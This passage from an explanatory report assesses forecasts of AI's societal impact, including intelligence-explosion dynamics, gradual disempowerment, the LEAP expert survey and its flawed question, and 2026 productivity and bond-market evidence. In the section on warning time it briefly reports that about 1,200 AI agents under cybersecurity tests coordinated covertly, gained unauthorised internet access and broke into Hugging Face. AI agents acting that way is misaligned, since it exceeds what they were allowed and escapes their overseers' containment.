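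The first row is based on Ho and Whitfill's estimate that the returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9. As with λ/β in the simple model, a value above 1 means that progress accelerates after full automation. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This projection is very uncertain, because the other four brakes are mostly unmeasured and any of them could matter more than diminishing returns.

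Ord studies the last brake more closely. His "generation time" is how long one generation of AI takes to produce the next, and he shows that a singularity requires it to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into a year. But if each takes at least a month, only four finish in that year. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential yet never reaches a singularity. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* ln *A*, for instance, *A* grows at an increasing rate but remains finite at every date.

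### How much time people would have

A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee useful warning, because each generation could bring a much larger improvement than the last. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI causes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that people can still learn from. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A much more capable group of agents might have been harder to stop.

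Uneven progress could give people more time. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyberattacks long before it does so generally. These early successes would act as a warning, provided superhuman ability in the first such field wasn't itself disastrous. They note that a model could become dangerous in biology before its developers had adequate safeguards, and that a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

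Institutions would struggle even with a slower acceleration than a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Most of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey would expect far slower progress, but the point about institutions doesn't depend on progress being that fast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on one vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

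### Three scenarios that look alike until 2027

Governments can't simply wait for economic data to show which scenario they are in. Korinek and colleagues report that their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. They say AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, which could mean that the effects will stay small or that a much larger change has just begun.

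The scenarios diverge late partly because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, in which AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks and performs 10% of the instances of those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030 the share of all work is 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. If each share grew at a constant rate, it would rise by about 35% a year in the modest scenario and 140% in the extreme one, reaching 1.9% and 3.4% by mid-2027.

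A single survey probably wouldn't settle which figure was closer to the truth. Korinek and colleagues chose their 10% starting point by judgment, after a Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI. Using 18% instead would raise the starting share from 1.4% to 2.5%, a difference equal to most of the gap between the scenarios a year later. Two surveys that asked the same questions a year apart would be more useful, because they should show whether the share had grown by a third or more than doubled, even if they measured it poorly. One year of rapid growth might give policymakers a reason to prepare before GDP or unemployment did, though it wouldn't prove that the extreme scenario was under way, since adoption could still stall.

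### Losing influence in small steps

People could also lose control without any sudden acceleration. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could steadily weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People have that influence partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems depend on people's work. A government that relies on workers' taxes and on human soldiers has a reason to keep both reasonably content. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from AI companies and machines did its policing.

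Changes in one area could reinforce changes in another. Companies that grow rich from automation might use their money to influence politics, and the resulting policies might encourage more automation. Rising prosperity could also hide people's loss of influence, because those who are getting richer have less reason to object.

A series of steps that are each easy to undo could add up to a change that is practically irreversible. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again the next year. After thirty years, though, there may be few trained accountants left, and a company that hired them might lose out to cheaper competitors. On Silver's scale, a long series of inventions at levels 6 and 7 might leave AI in the dominant position that defines level 10, without any invention at level 9.

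One objection is that people would react before it was too late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies a shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Workers who lost their jobs could still vote, and might vote to slow AI down. Such a backlash seems likely in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches almost 12%. It is much less likely if change is slow and incomes keep rising, the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues most.

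### What could give warning

The signs of runaway AI research would appear first inside companies, because developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report what share of research contributions AI makes and how fast algorithms become more efficient. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would help economists estimate the returns to research. Current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal work or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Generation time would be worth adding, because outsiders see only release dates and can't tell when one model began to help build the next.

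Better reporting wouldn't remove all the doubt, because METR couldn't clearly settle whether AI progress had doubled in speed even with Anthropic's private data. On this path, a government would probably have to act on a forecast or on several imperfect signs, since waiting for certainty could use up most of the time available.

Detecting gradual disempowerment requires indicators with a fixed baseline. Suppose people make the final decision in every welfare case today, and that share falls by 3% of its current value each year. After 23 years, people would decide only half the cases (0.97^23 ≈ 0.50). A trigger that required a 10% fall in one year would never go off, but one that required a 10% fall from today's level would go off in the fourth year. Labour's share of income shows how easily a slow change can pass without a response. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, it falls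 by about four percentage points in four years. It fell only slightly more than that in the United States over the four decades after 1980.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking economic, cultural and political indicators together. Besides labour's share, a government could record how much of its tax revenue comes from wages, how much of what people read and watch is made by AI, and how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. A fall in the last figure would be ambiguous, because officials might overrule AI less often either because it had become more accurate or because they no longer felt able to challenge it. Kulveit and colleagues also don't know where the tipping points are, so a government using these measures would still have to set limits without knowing how close it was to the point of no return.

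## How forecasters use an impact scale, and how their answers can be scored

A government that acts on forecasts of AI's impact needs to know what the forecasters believe and how far to trust them, and a single survey question rarely reveals both. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel two broad questions about AI's future. One used the Technological Richter Scale to ask panelists for their own beliefs, but nobody will ever score those answers. The institute designed the other question so that it could score the answers, but it then described those answers incorrectly.

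### The panel and the question

The institute surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one. Superforecasters receive half as much, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

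People who agree to forecast AI every month may not be typical of their fields. Among the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those the institute originally set out to reach. 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for things the institute didn't measure, such as how strongly the experts already felt about AI.

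The institute asked the Richter question in its first survey, in the summer of 2025. Respondents divided 100% among levels 5 to 10 to give the probability, at the end of 2040, "for AI achieving the following levels of net impact on human society". Each level came with a few examples, most of them Silver's, though the institute added the Industrial Revolution to level 9. The institute said the question would "not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". Since it could not award prizes for accuracy, it offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations.

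The word "net" makes it somewhat unclear what people were forecasting. AI that cured most cancers and also helped start a major war would rank very high on Silver's scale, because both good and bad effects count toward the ranking. A respondent who subtracted the harm from the benefit might place the same AI several levels lower.

### What the panel expected in 2025 and 2026

The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The table shows the average probability that each group gave.

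| Group and year | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, experts in 2025 gave a 15% chance that AI would reach only level 6 or below, which would make it no more important than the video recorder. In 2026 they gave a 24% chance that AI would be at level 9 at the end of 2040, and an 11% chance that it would be at level 10. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9. That view and the experts' forecast could both be right if AI reached level 9 shortly before the end of 2040.

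Some of the change between the two years could come from different people answering, so the Forecasting Research Institute also compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, but 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

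Respondents disagreed about the present as well as the future. Murphy and colleagues found that many of those who gave high forecasts in 2025 thought AI had already reached level 7, and a few argued for level 8. Those with low forecasts often put AI at 5 or 6, and one described it as an extension of the internet. Waiting until 2040 wouldn't necessarily settle the question, because people looking at the same world could still choose levels two or three steps apart.

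### Why the average level misleads

If each step on the scale is tenfold, as Silver says, averaging the levels gives a very different answer from averaging the effects. The mean of 8.06, which seems to rank AI almost as high as electricity, may therefore be misleading.

Let the effect of a level 8 technology be 1 unit, so that level 9 is 10 units and level 10 is 100. Suppose that the 30% the experts gave to lower levels all belongs at level 7, which is 0.1 units. The expected effect is then

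0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 13.8 units

The expected effect is about 14 times that of a level 8 technology, or roughly level 9.1 (8 + log₁₀ 13.8). Level 10 accounts for 80% of the total, although the experts gave it only an 11% chance. The lowest levels hardly affect the total. Moving their 30% chance down to level 5 would change it by less than 0.03 units, where one unit is the effect of a level 8 technology.

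Averaging the levels means averaging exponents. A mean level of 8.06 corresponds to 10^0.06, or about 1.15, times the effect of a level 8 technology. So depending on the method, much the same forecasts imply that AI will matter either slightly more than electricity or 14 times as much.

The same change in the mean can also come from very different shifts in probability. The experts' mean rose by 0.20 between surveys, which could result from moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 or from level 9 to level 10. The first shift would add 0.18 units of expected effect, while the second would add 18. The actual rise probably came more from the middle of the scale, since the share of repeat experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

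The figure of 14 depends heavily on the assumed step size, however, and could depend heavily on one forecaster's answer. The institute told respondents that the scale was "roughly logarithmic" but not that each step was tenfold. If they had threefold steps in mind, the expected effect would be only about 2.2 times that of level 8, or level 8.7 on their scale. The 11% for level 10 is also an average across forecasters. Three forecasters who answered 0%, 3% and 30% would produce the same average, and most of the expected effect would then come from the one who answered 30%.

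| Summary | Experts in 2026 | Suitable use | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median level | 8 | Describing the middle of expert opinion | Only that the levels are in order |
| Probability of level 9 or above | 35% | Deciding whether to prepare for a change of that size | Only that the levels are in order |
| Mean level | 8.06 (repeat participants) | Following the same people over time | Every step counts equally |
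| Expected effect | About 14 times level 8 | Deciding how much to spend on unlikely but enormous outcomes | Every step is tenfold |

For most policy purposes, the probability of reaching a given level seems the best of the four, because it is easy to explain and doesn't depend on how the levels are spaced. None of the four shows whether the effects would be good. When the institute asked about that separately in 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

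### A question with a right answer

The institute normally scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 by answering 30%, and 0.25 by answering 50%. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters always get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. It can't be used to score answers to the Richter question, because that question has no outcome to compare them with.

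The other broad question in the first survey does have a right answer. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which economists later considered, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of progress. In December 2030 it will ask the panel to choose. The percentages who pick each scenario will be the right answer, even if many panelists misjudge AI progress.

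On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Superforecasters answered 14% for rapid, and the public 26%. The institute first reported these as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecast of how people will vote can differ a lot from the forecaster's own belief.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects a fifth of panelists to misjudge it either way. If progress is rapid, 80% of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is

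0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

The institute scores such estimates by squared error, so this person's best answer is the average, 26%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. Reading the 26% as a probability would overstate the person's belief by a factor of 2.6.

The calculation can also be reversed to infer forecasters' beliefs from their answers. If everyone expected a share *e* of the panel to misjudge progress, an answer of *a* would imply a probability of rapid progress of (*a* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). The experts' 23% could therefore mean a 23% chance of rapid progress if they expected no mistakes, 16% if they expected a tenth of the panel to be wrong, or 5% if they expected a fifth. The superforecasters' 14% is too low to fit an expected error rate of a fifth. Either they expected fewer errors, or many of them gave their own probability of rapid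 progress.

### What the critics found

Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem within days of the results appearing, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard compared the question with asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted again. That percentage will be close to 0% or 100%, and neither figure is the chance of an eruption. Likewise, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

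A blogger who writes as titotal took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, and showed that the institute had mixed up three questions. The institute had asked what share of the panel would pick rapid progress, but a footnote described the answer as the probability that the panel would pick it, and the main text treated it as the probability that rapid progress would happen. If the researchers confused the three questions, respondents probably did too, especially since several pages of scenario descriptions followed the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong one. Rewording the results can't fix this, because nobody knows which question each person answered.

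Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress in programming and household robots. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and argued that the lack of a slower option would push people's estimates up. The programming part looks much less ambitious now that the best models can finish some software tasks that take a person a week. The objection to the design still stands, because someone who expected AI to stall had to choose the same scenario as someone who expected all the progress it described.

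As evidence that wording matters, Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds alongside examples such as a lightning strike. One of the panel's researchers replied that the gap arose because tiny probabilities are particularly hard to estimate. That seems right, and an estimate of 28% could not rise by even a factor of four without exceeding 100%. But a much smaller shift would still matter here, and measuring it would require asking forecasters a second version of the question.

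### The institute's reply and corrections

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper in late 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* confirms that it changed the wording there too. The researchers also agreed that they should have kept the words "best matching". A person could think that the slow scenario describes 2030 better than the other two do without expecting everything in it to come true.

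Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the question itself, arguing that asking about the vote lets the institute reward accuracy and separates a person's own opinion from the panel's. For example, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. But as titotal replied, one number can't separate the two opinions. A person who answers 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, or might think that the panel will vote at random.

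Karger also pointed out that this question had little effect on the white paper's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. Here titotal agreed, but noted that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, so readers were likely to quote this one. Copies of the original white paper that are still online give the 23% as a probability.

As a remedy, titotal proposed asking first for the person's own probability, then for the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Nobody could score the first answer, but the others would show how much the person trusts the panel. This is clearly better than the original question, though it would make the survey longer. The institute's later questions are closer to this proposal. Its survey of economists, by Karger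 and colleagues, reports the probability that each scenario will most closely match 2030. Its 2026 question on artificial general intelligence also asked for a true probability, though still the probability of a majority vote.

### Settling the question by vote

A panel that votes later can consider effects that no statistic measures, such as a change in who holds power. Such a vote would also be easy to add to the Richter question, by asking what share of the panel will place AI at level 8 or above in December 2040.

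The result would depend on who votes. The institute told respondents in 2025 that the panel was 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but among the experts who completed the first three surveys the shares were 22% and 20%. It has promised to recruit a panel with the original mix if the composition changes significantly. The mix may not matter much, because the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. A greater danger is that standards drift over fifteen years, as people who grow up with a technology stop noticing it. The institute could check for this by asking the same voters to grade the car and the internet. If the internet's grade had fallen from 8 to 7 by 2040, a 7 for AI would indicate a larger impact than a 7 does today.

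A small group of judges could also decide the answers. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves questions such as whether AI designs account for 15% of American patents to the best estimate of a "resolution council". This is cheaper than surveying hundreds of experts, but one member's bias would affect the result far more.

Researchers can score forecasts without waiting for an outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. On questions with known answers, these people were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than a control group. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this might work because people who expect other teams to aim for the truth can best predict their answers by aiming for it too. The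 method gives no protection against a mistake that everyone shares, which is a serious weakness for forecasts about AI in 2040, as nobody has experience of forecasting anything similar. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

### Fixed indicators and bundles

Forecasts about indicators can be scored much sooner. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked for the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview was already in that range on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected the task length to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If this length doubled every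 3.6 months, as METR's main measure did later in the year, it would have reached eight hours by about October 2026.

Earlier results also suggest that forecasters are often too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which forecasters predicted how language models would score on three tests. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models later achieved, and superforecasters had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close to the result on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tested cybersecurity skills.

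Even fixed indicators can be revised or misread. When the institute asked how many American work hours generative AI would assist, it showed respondents a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a study. A later version implied about 4%. The institute also had to drop a question about AI in schools because people had read it in opposite ways.

An accurate indicator may still be of little help with the questions people disagree on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions that would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together by 2030. The typical pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and one of the best questions was expected to close that gap by only 1.2 points. Forecasting test scores well is therefore only weak evidence that someone is right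 about level 10.

A bundle of questions could combine the speed of indicators with the breadth of a vote. The institute might ask forecasters for the chance that AI assists with at least 30% of American work hours in 2040. It might also ask what share of panelists would then place AI at level 8 or above if that happens, and what share would if it doesn't. Two forecasters could predict the same overall vote for different reasons.

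| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI assists with 30% of work hours | 60% | 20% |
| Share choosing level 8 or above if it does | 80% | 96% |
| Share choosing level 8 or above if it doesn't | 40% | 56% |
| Expected share overall | 64% | 64% |

Forecaster A expects wide use and thinks the vote depends heavily on it. Forecaster B expects much less use but thinks AI will matter anyway, perhaps through science or war. A question about the vote alone would make them look identical. With the bundle, surveys of working hours could start to show whose forecast of use is more accurate by 2030, ten years before the vote. However, only one of each forecaster's two conditional answers can be scored, because AI will either reach 30% of work hours or it won't.

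## Where the AI of late 2026 stands on these scales

Forecasts of AI's impact in 2040 start from a view of its impact today, which is also disputed. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the conclusions of its third report, from November. The panel thinks AI is already transforming mathematics, software development, science and the creative industries, and has become a transformative force in active wars. But the panel found no economic effect in national statistics or company returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

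These findings are compatible, because a field can change completely without adding much to national output. The panel seems to use "transforming" in its everyday sense, so its verdict doesn't show whether AI meets any particular scale's criteria.

### Is the change in any one field irreversible?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone borrow a definition of irreversible change that sets three conditions. The effects must persist, undoing them must be either impossible or enormously expensive, and the change must bring about, damage or remove something that has no functional equivalent. Mathematical research is a good test case because the change there is recent and easy to describe. AI now solves problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites the recent apparent resolution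 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each.

The change in how people do research is a better candidate for a transformative effect of AI than the proofs it produces. Those proofs can't be unpublished, but that is true of every published proof, so it can't be enough to make AI transformative. A university could try to return to human-only mathematics, but it would struggle to enforce the rule, since someone who gets the key idea from an AI model can write out the proof by hand. It would also fall behind universities without the rule. Restoring the old practice everywhere would take an agreement among universities and journals in all the main research countries. Even if the leading companies withdrew their models, people could go on using models with downloadable weights.

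The third condition is less clearly met. Mathematicians who trained before these systems existed can still find proofs without them, so the systems have a functional equivalent in 2026. That equivalent may be scarce by 2050 if students stop learning to find proofs themselves. Mathematical research also employs few people, though physics and cryptography depend on its results.

Warfare is obviously important enough. As with nuclear weapons, incentives make the change hard to reverse, because an army that gives up AI may face an enemy that hasn't. But countries have given up weapons they still knew how to make. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed all their declared stockpiles. A treaty on military AI would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count shells, but an army can hide targeting software on ordinary servers. Reversal is therefore conceivable, but it would depend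 on cooperation between rivals who could each gain by cheating.

The strongest case may be the loss of trust in recordings. The AI100 panel concludes that AI-generated images, audio and video have ended a century-old assumption that such evidence is inherently trustworthy. Governments can't eliminate the knowledge of how to generate convincing video. Camera makers could add digital signatures to show that a picture came straight from a sensor, but replacing the world's phones would take years, and signatures wouldn't help verify older recordings. The change extends beyond one sector, affecting courts, newspapers and families. Together with AI's effects on warfare, it supports a reasonable case that AI has reached the lowest of the three levels by its actual effects.

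### Productivity since 2019

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a pervasive increase in economic productivity as an indicator of the middle level. The latest American figures look promising at first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020.

A single quarter is weak evidence, however, and longer periods are more informative. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter as 3.6%. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%, up from the 2.1% reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

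| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Manufacturing only, late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% |

How much of the pickup in productivity growth is due to AI depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If productivity would otherwise have kept growing by 1.5% a year, output per hour is now about 5.4% higher than it would have been. If productivity growth would have returned to its post-war average anyway, the gain is only about 0.7%. Neither figure is an estimate of AI's effect, because the period includes three years before ChatGPT's release. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects factors older than generative AI.

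The rise in productivity is not widespread either, since manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares industries by their exposure to AI, because AI might be expected to help office work first. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services. But the trends have been fairly consistent over time, whereas a large effect from AI should have widened the gap in growth rates.

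A small effect could easily escape notice in these statistics. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from an estimate that AI performed about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If AI made that work 35% more productive, the gain they assume for 2030 in their modest scenario, their formula gives 0.014 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 0.25% more output, before counting any extra capital. With the extreme scenario's gain of 123%, the result is about 0.7%. Both figures are AI's total effect so far, not its yearly effect. The bureau's revision to a single year's growth was 0.3 percentage points, larger than the whole effect in the first calculation.

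### Building data centres and using AI

Investment in AI is much easier to see than the gains from using it. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts American investment at about $286 billion in 2025. Constantin, citing the AI100 report, writes that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of that year's gains in the US stock market.

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it productively, but imports reduce the contribution. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on foreign servers, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $3 billion. Soto and colleagues subtracted imports from investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment. They found a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied a lot between quarters because imports often offset much of the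 investment.

Even these estimates depend on guesses about which spending to attribute to AI. The American national accounts have no separate line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*). Researchers can extend the pre-2023 trend in computer spending and attribute any spending above it to AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that this may become less reliable as other trends affect that spending. The large cloud companies' capital spending is an imperfect substitute, because it includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out much of the capacity they lease.

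Carollo and colleagues find that the building boom has also pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs, and that software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Higher inflation is an effect on the economy, but it isn't the productivity gain that would put AI at the middle level.

Some of the benefits from using AI never enter GDP. futureproof.work's *AI's Economic Impact and Human Oversight* discusses the AI Index's estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers. That is a little over half a percent of American GDP, so household benefits may be as large as all the workplace gains that productivity statistics could have missed. The two combined would still leave AI's impact far short of electricity's.

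### Light use and slower hiring

Productivity gains this small are unsurprising, since Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though adoption is growing rapidly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". The measured gains at these firms are smaller than the ones executives perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from innovation and stronger demand, and less from cutting costs, which may be one reason few workers have lost their jobs.

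Unemployment remains moderate, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Stanford HAI (2026) also sees signs, in the economy chapter of its AI Index, that the effects fall disproportionately on the youngest workers in exposed occupations. A rise in layoffs would therefore be a late warning sign, and the number of entry-level openings might be a better one.

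In their main analysis, Highfill and Samuels found that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, which seems to contradict that result. Both results might be correct, because an industry could hire more young people overall while taking on fewer junior programmers. But Highfill and Samuels' finding became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became pervasive. AI spread over several years, so there's no obvious date to divide "before" from "after".

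Labour's share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. AI may have contributed, but the share had already been falling for decades, which makes this measure even harder to interpret.

### Why muted figures fit opposite forecasts

Korinek and colleagues note that today's muted figures could last or could precede an extreme change. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) gives reasons for each possibility. AI's total contribution might stay small because it helps with too few of the economy's tasks or is poorly suited to the most valuable ones. Alternatively, firms may still be reorganising, and the results may be slow to appear in the statistics.

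Muted figures should therefore change people's minds only slightly. Suppose someone gives the extreme path a 20% chance, and thinks figures like today's would be 95% likely on a modest path and 80% likely this early on an extreme one. They should lower their 20% to about 17%, calculated as (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95). The same figures in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against the extreme path, because it should look very different by then.

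The two readings have different implications for governments. Existing institutions need little adjustment if the effects stay small, but Korinek and colleagues think the ways people receive income may have to change if AI greatly raises output while displacing workers. Soto and colleagues judge that the economy is still in a "buildout phase" and would look for three signs that this phase is ending: a sustained change in the job market for workers exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany the investment, and a widening productivity gap between exposed and other industries.

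### What bond prices imply

Investors don't have to wait for those signs, since the price of a long-term bond depends on what they expect over decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that expectations of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A simple version of the reasoning is

r ≈ ρ + γg + p − u

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the consumption growth they expect, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. The yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless, such as human extinction, is p. The last term, u, reflects saving as a precaution against an uncertain future. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead, so rates should rise in both cases.

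Because real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within those 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Their method can't distinguish AI that brings abundance from AI that causes extinction, but this doesn't matter for placing AI on Silver's scale, since level 10 can be either.

The method is much better at ruling out near-certainty than at ruling out a serious possibility. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that a 30-year bond will be worthless to them when it matures, because they will be dead or goods will be almost free. The bond loses a fifth of its price, and its yield rises by −ln(0.8) / 30, or about 0.74 percentage points. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points and a 90% chance 7.7. Other forces could easily hide a rise of 0.74 points. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note, for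 example, that Federal Reserve Governor Miran thought recent fiscal policy, including tariffs, was strongly pushing down the economy's underlying real rate.

Looking at changes over a few weeks avoids some of these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared the changes in yields with those around 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

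Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of them, which they counted as good news about AI progress, and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the good news, and the falls were statistically significant only there. The pattern held after controlling for economic news and market volatility.

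This is decent evidence that AI news affects the bond market, though 30 events is a small sample and the result loses significance when certain sets of two or three are left out. Yields also began to fall before the releases, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models. It's much less clear what investors concluded, because Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields should rise on news of faster growth. If a simple model with γ at 2 is taken literally, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

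That literal reading looks implausible once the effects of the releases are added up. If nothing had reversed them, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to become far more pessimistic about growth, or to have initially believed that the chance of extinction or near-limitless wealth was remarkably high.

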